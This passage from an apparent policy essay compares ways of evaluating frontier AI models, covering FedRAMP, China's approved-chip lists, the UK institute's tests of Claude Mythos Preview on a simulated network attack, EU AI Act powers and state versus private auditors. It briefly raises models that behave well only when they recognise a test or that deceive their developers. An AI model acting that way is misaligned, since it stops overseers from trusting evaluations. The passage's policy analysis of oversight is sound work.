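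Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until then, defence contractors should treat the surviving designation as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

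Anthropic's lawyer called the blacklisting permanent. If it is, the department has replaced an ongoing assessment, repeated for each new model, with a single decision.

### FedRAMP's monthly scans and China's list of chips

Claude's approval in June 2025 came partly through FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for American federal agencies. After authorisation, FedRAMP's long-standing rules require the provider to scan its systems for vulnerabilities every month, report the results and normally repair serious flaws within 30 days. An outside assessor tests the service again each year, and the provider needs approval for significant changes. An agency can withdraw its authorisation if the provider falls behind on these requirements.

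FedRAMP is much closer to ongoing verification than a Common Criteria certificate is, but it mainly checks the computers and accounts around a model, such as who can log in and whether the software has known flaws. A service could pass every scan even if its model gives dangerous advice or behaves well only when it recognises a test.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests extending FedRAMP to AI developers. Companies that wanted federal business would submit a security plan, undergo outside audits and report incidents, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The government could suspend a company that failed to comply. The study rates the likely security benefit as medium because companies could avoid the rules by not selling to the government, and very strict rules might encourage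 this.

China publishes lists of approved products. In May 2026 its security and reliability assessment included AI chips for the first time, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). Chips from Huawei's HiSilicon, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads passed. Two state-backed centres carried out the assessment, which also covers processors, operating systems, databases and the chips that control printers.

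The Chinese centres assess the developer as well as the product. They consider who controls the core technology, what security safeguards exist, and whether the company can keep making and supporting the product. The last question would have been useful in Britain, where American sanctions threatened Huawei's supplies. All the chip companies that MLex names are Chinese, so the list may also steer buyers away from American chips. The criteria cover a product's whole life, but the published result records only a pass at one date. Results on earlier lists were valid for three years, which is a long time for an AI chip.

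### Testing Claude Mythos Preview twice

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier models, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share models with it before release. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model.

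In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May the institute had tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which finished it in 6 of 10.

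Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The result therefore suggests that the model had improved, but it is not strong evidence by itself.

If the difference is real, it would matter a lot to a defender. Suppose an attacker can try three times, with the same independent chance of success each time. The probability of getting in at least once is about 66% if that chance is 3 in 10, and about 94% if it is 6 in 10. Anyone who had planned around the April figure would have needed to revise the plan within weeks. Both checkpoints also had the same public name, so a verdict on "Claude Mythos Preview" would have been ambiguous, as Huawei's reused version numbers were.

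The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so this test is not enough to support CEPA's summary that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

The institute does not claim to certify models. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it described an evaluation as a snapshot and thought the science too young to declare a system safe. It suggested testing again in three situations:

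- A model overtakes the previous best, either during training or after release.
- The developer changes the system significantly, for example by connecting the model to a new tool.
- Someone outside the company finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities or get past its safeguards.

These would make sensible validity conditions, though the third is hard to monitor because attackers may keep effective methods secret. The institute also planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and then examine surprising results in more depth for up to several weeks. A newer checkpoint might exist by then.

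The institute cannot block a release, and it can see unreleased models only if the companies agree. If it found a dangerous weakness the day before a launch, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company would decide what to do. The institute's influence comes from its reputation and from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with governments.

CAISI has a similar weakness. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements allow more tests, but testing before release would still miss research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

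### What regulators can require

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator discussed here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an API or more direct access, such as source code, or appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

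The Act sets no timetable for these inspections. The Commission can evaluate a model when it can't get the answers it needs from documents or when it suspects a risk on a European scale. In between, it relies on developers to assess their own most powerful models and report serious incidents. Those that signed the EU's code of practice also promised to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Developers therefore do most of the continuing assessment. Unlike the British institute, the Commission can check their work without permission and act on what it finds.

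Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Annual audits may be frequent enough to review a company's management, but not to keep findings about its models current. Their value will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

California is setting up a registry of AI auditors. The registry can help customers identify auditors and give the state a place to record misconduct, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. A separate California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which could hurt a small company but would be a minor expense for a developer that spends billions on computing.

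The White House accord is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. A company that broke these promises might lose favour with the president, but the accord imposes no fines. A government could later turn the promises into law, and companies that had already hired auditors would find it harder to argue that audits were impossible.

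### A state centre or private auditors

Nobody appears to have proposed, by name, an AI version of HCSEC, with its vetted examiners and government-approved test programme. The closest proposal, from Mitch and colleagues, is for a new institute in the US Commerce Department that would inspect high-risk developers in person, try to break into their systems and protect whistleblowers. Unlike HCSEC, it could also penalise companies or suspend their operations.

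The study rates this option highest of four for security and compliance, but also the most burdensome for industry. It draws on interviews with experts and on seven American compliance schemes in sectors such as nuclear power and chemicals. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, so they do not show that a state institute would be better at detecting whether a model deceives its developers.

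A state centre would struggle to find staff. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go directly into industry, and that universities cannot match industry pay. Governments usually can't either. The British institute has still recruited from DeepMind and other leading companies. Private evaluators can pay more than governments and hire foreigners more easily, but they compete for the same few people.

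Government evaluators can use classified intelligence that private evaluators never see. For example, knowing which steps have stopped real attempts to build a biological weapon makes it easier to judge whether a model would help someone build one. But secrecy also makes it easy to hide unwelcome results. CEPA reports that the US began a classified process for testing models in June 2026. Britain stopped publishing the Huawei reports after 2021. A private evaluator with a firm right to publish could be more useful to the public, even if it knew less.

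Political pressure is hard to dismiss after the Anthropic case. An independent state laboratory might have protected the company, because a published finding that Anthropic could not alter installed models would have undermined Michael's memo. But if the laboratory had answered to Hegseth, he might have asked it for evidence against a company he had already condemned. Private evaluators also face pressure, because a company can end their access, but these evaluators can't ban anyone from government work.

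HCSEC examined one supplier, while CAISI alone has agreements with five AI developers. Giving each developer a team the size of HCSEC's would take about 200 vetted specialists. A single shared centre would need fewer and could run the same tests on every company's models, which would correct one of the main weaknesses of the Huawei scheme. But the companies already fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and a shared centre would hold secrets from all of them, so ownership by one supplier, as at HCSEC, would not work.

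Governments also depend on the companies they would be examining. In February, Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security or to invoke a law compelling it to supply Claude as essential to national security. A department that needs a product this badly may find it hard to accept a report that the product is unsafe. The British institute, by contrast, has little to bargain with. Britain could threaten Huawei with the loss of a valuable market, but an American AI company would probably lose much less by withdrawing from Britain.

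Hatheway prefers a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and a mix of public and philanthropic money. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish the results. They could also examine matters that national security officials may neglect, such as privacy. Getting access would be difficult because companies often refuse it to researchers they have no relationship with.

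A government could give private evaluators a legal right of access without employing them. The EU can already do this by appointing independent experts, while the Commission keeps the power to restrict a model. This approach would also let a regulator send two competing teams to examine the same model, if it could find enough experts who didn't depend on the developer for work.
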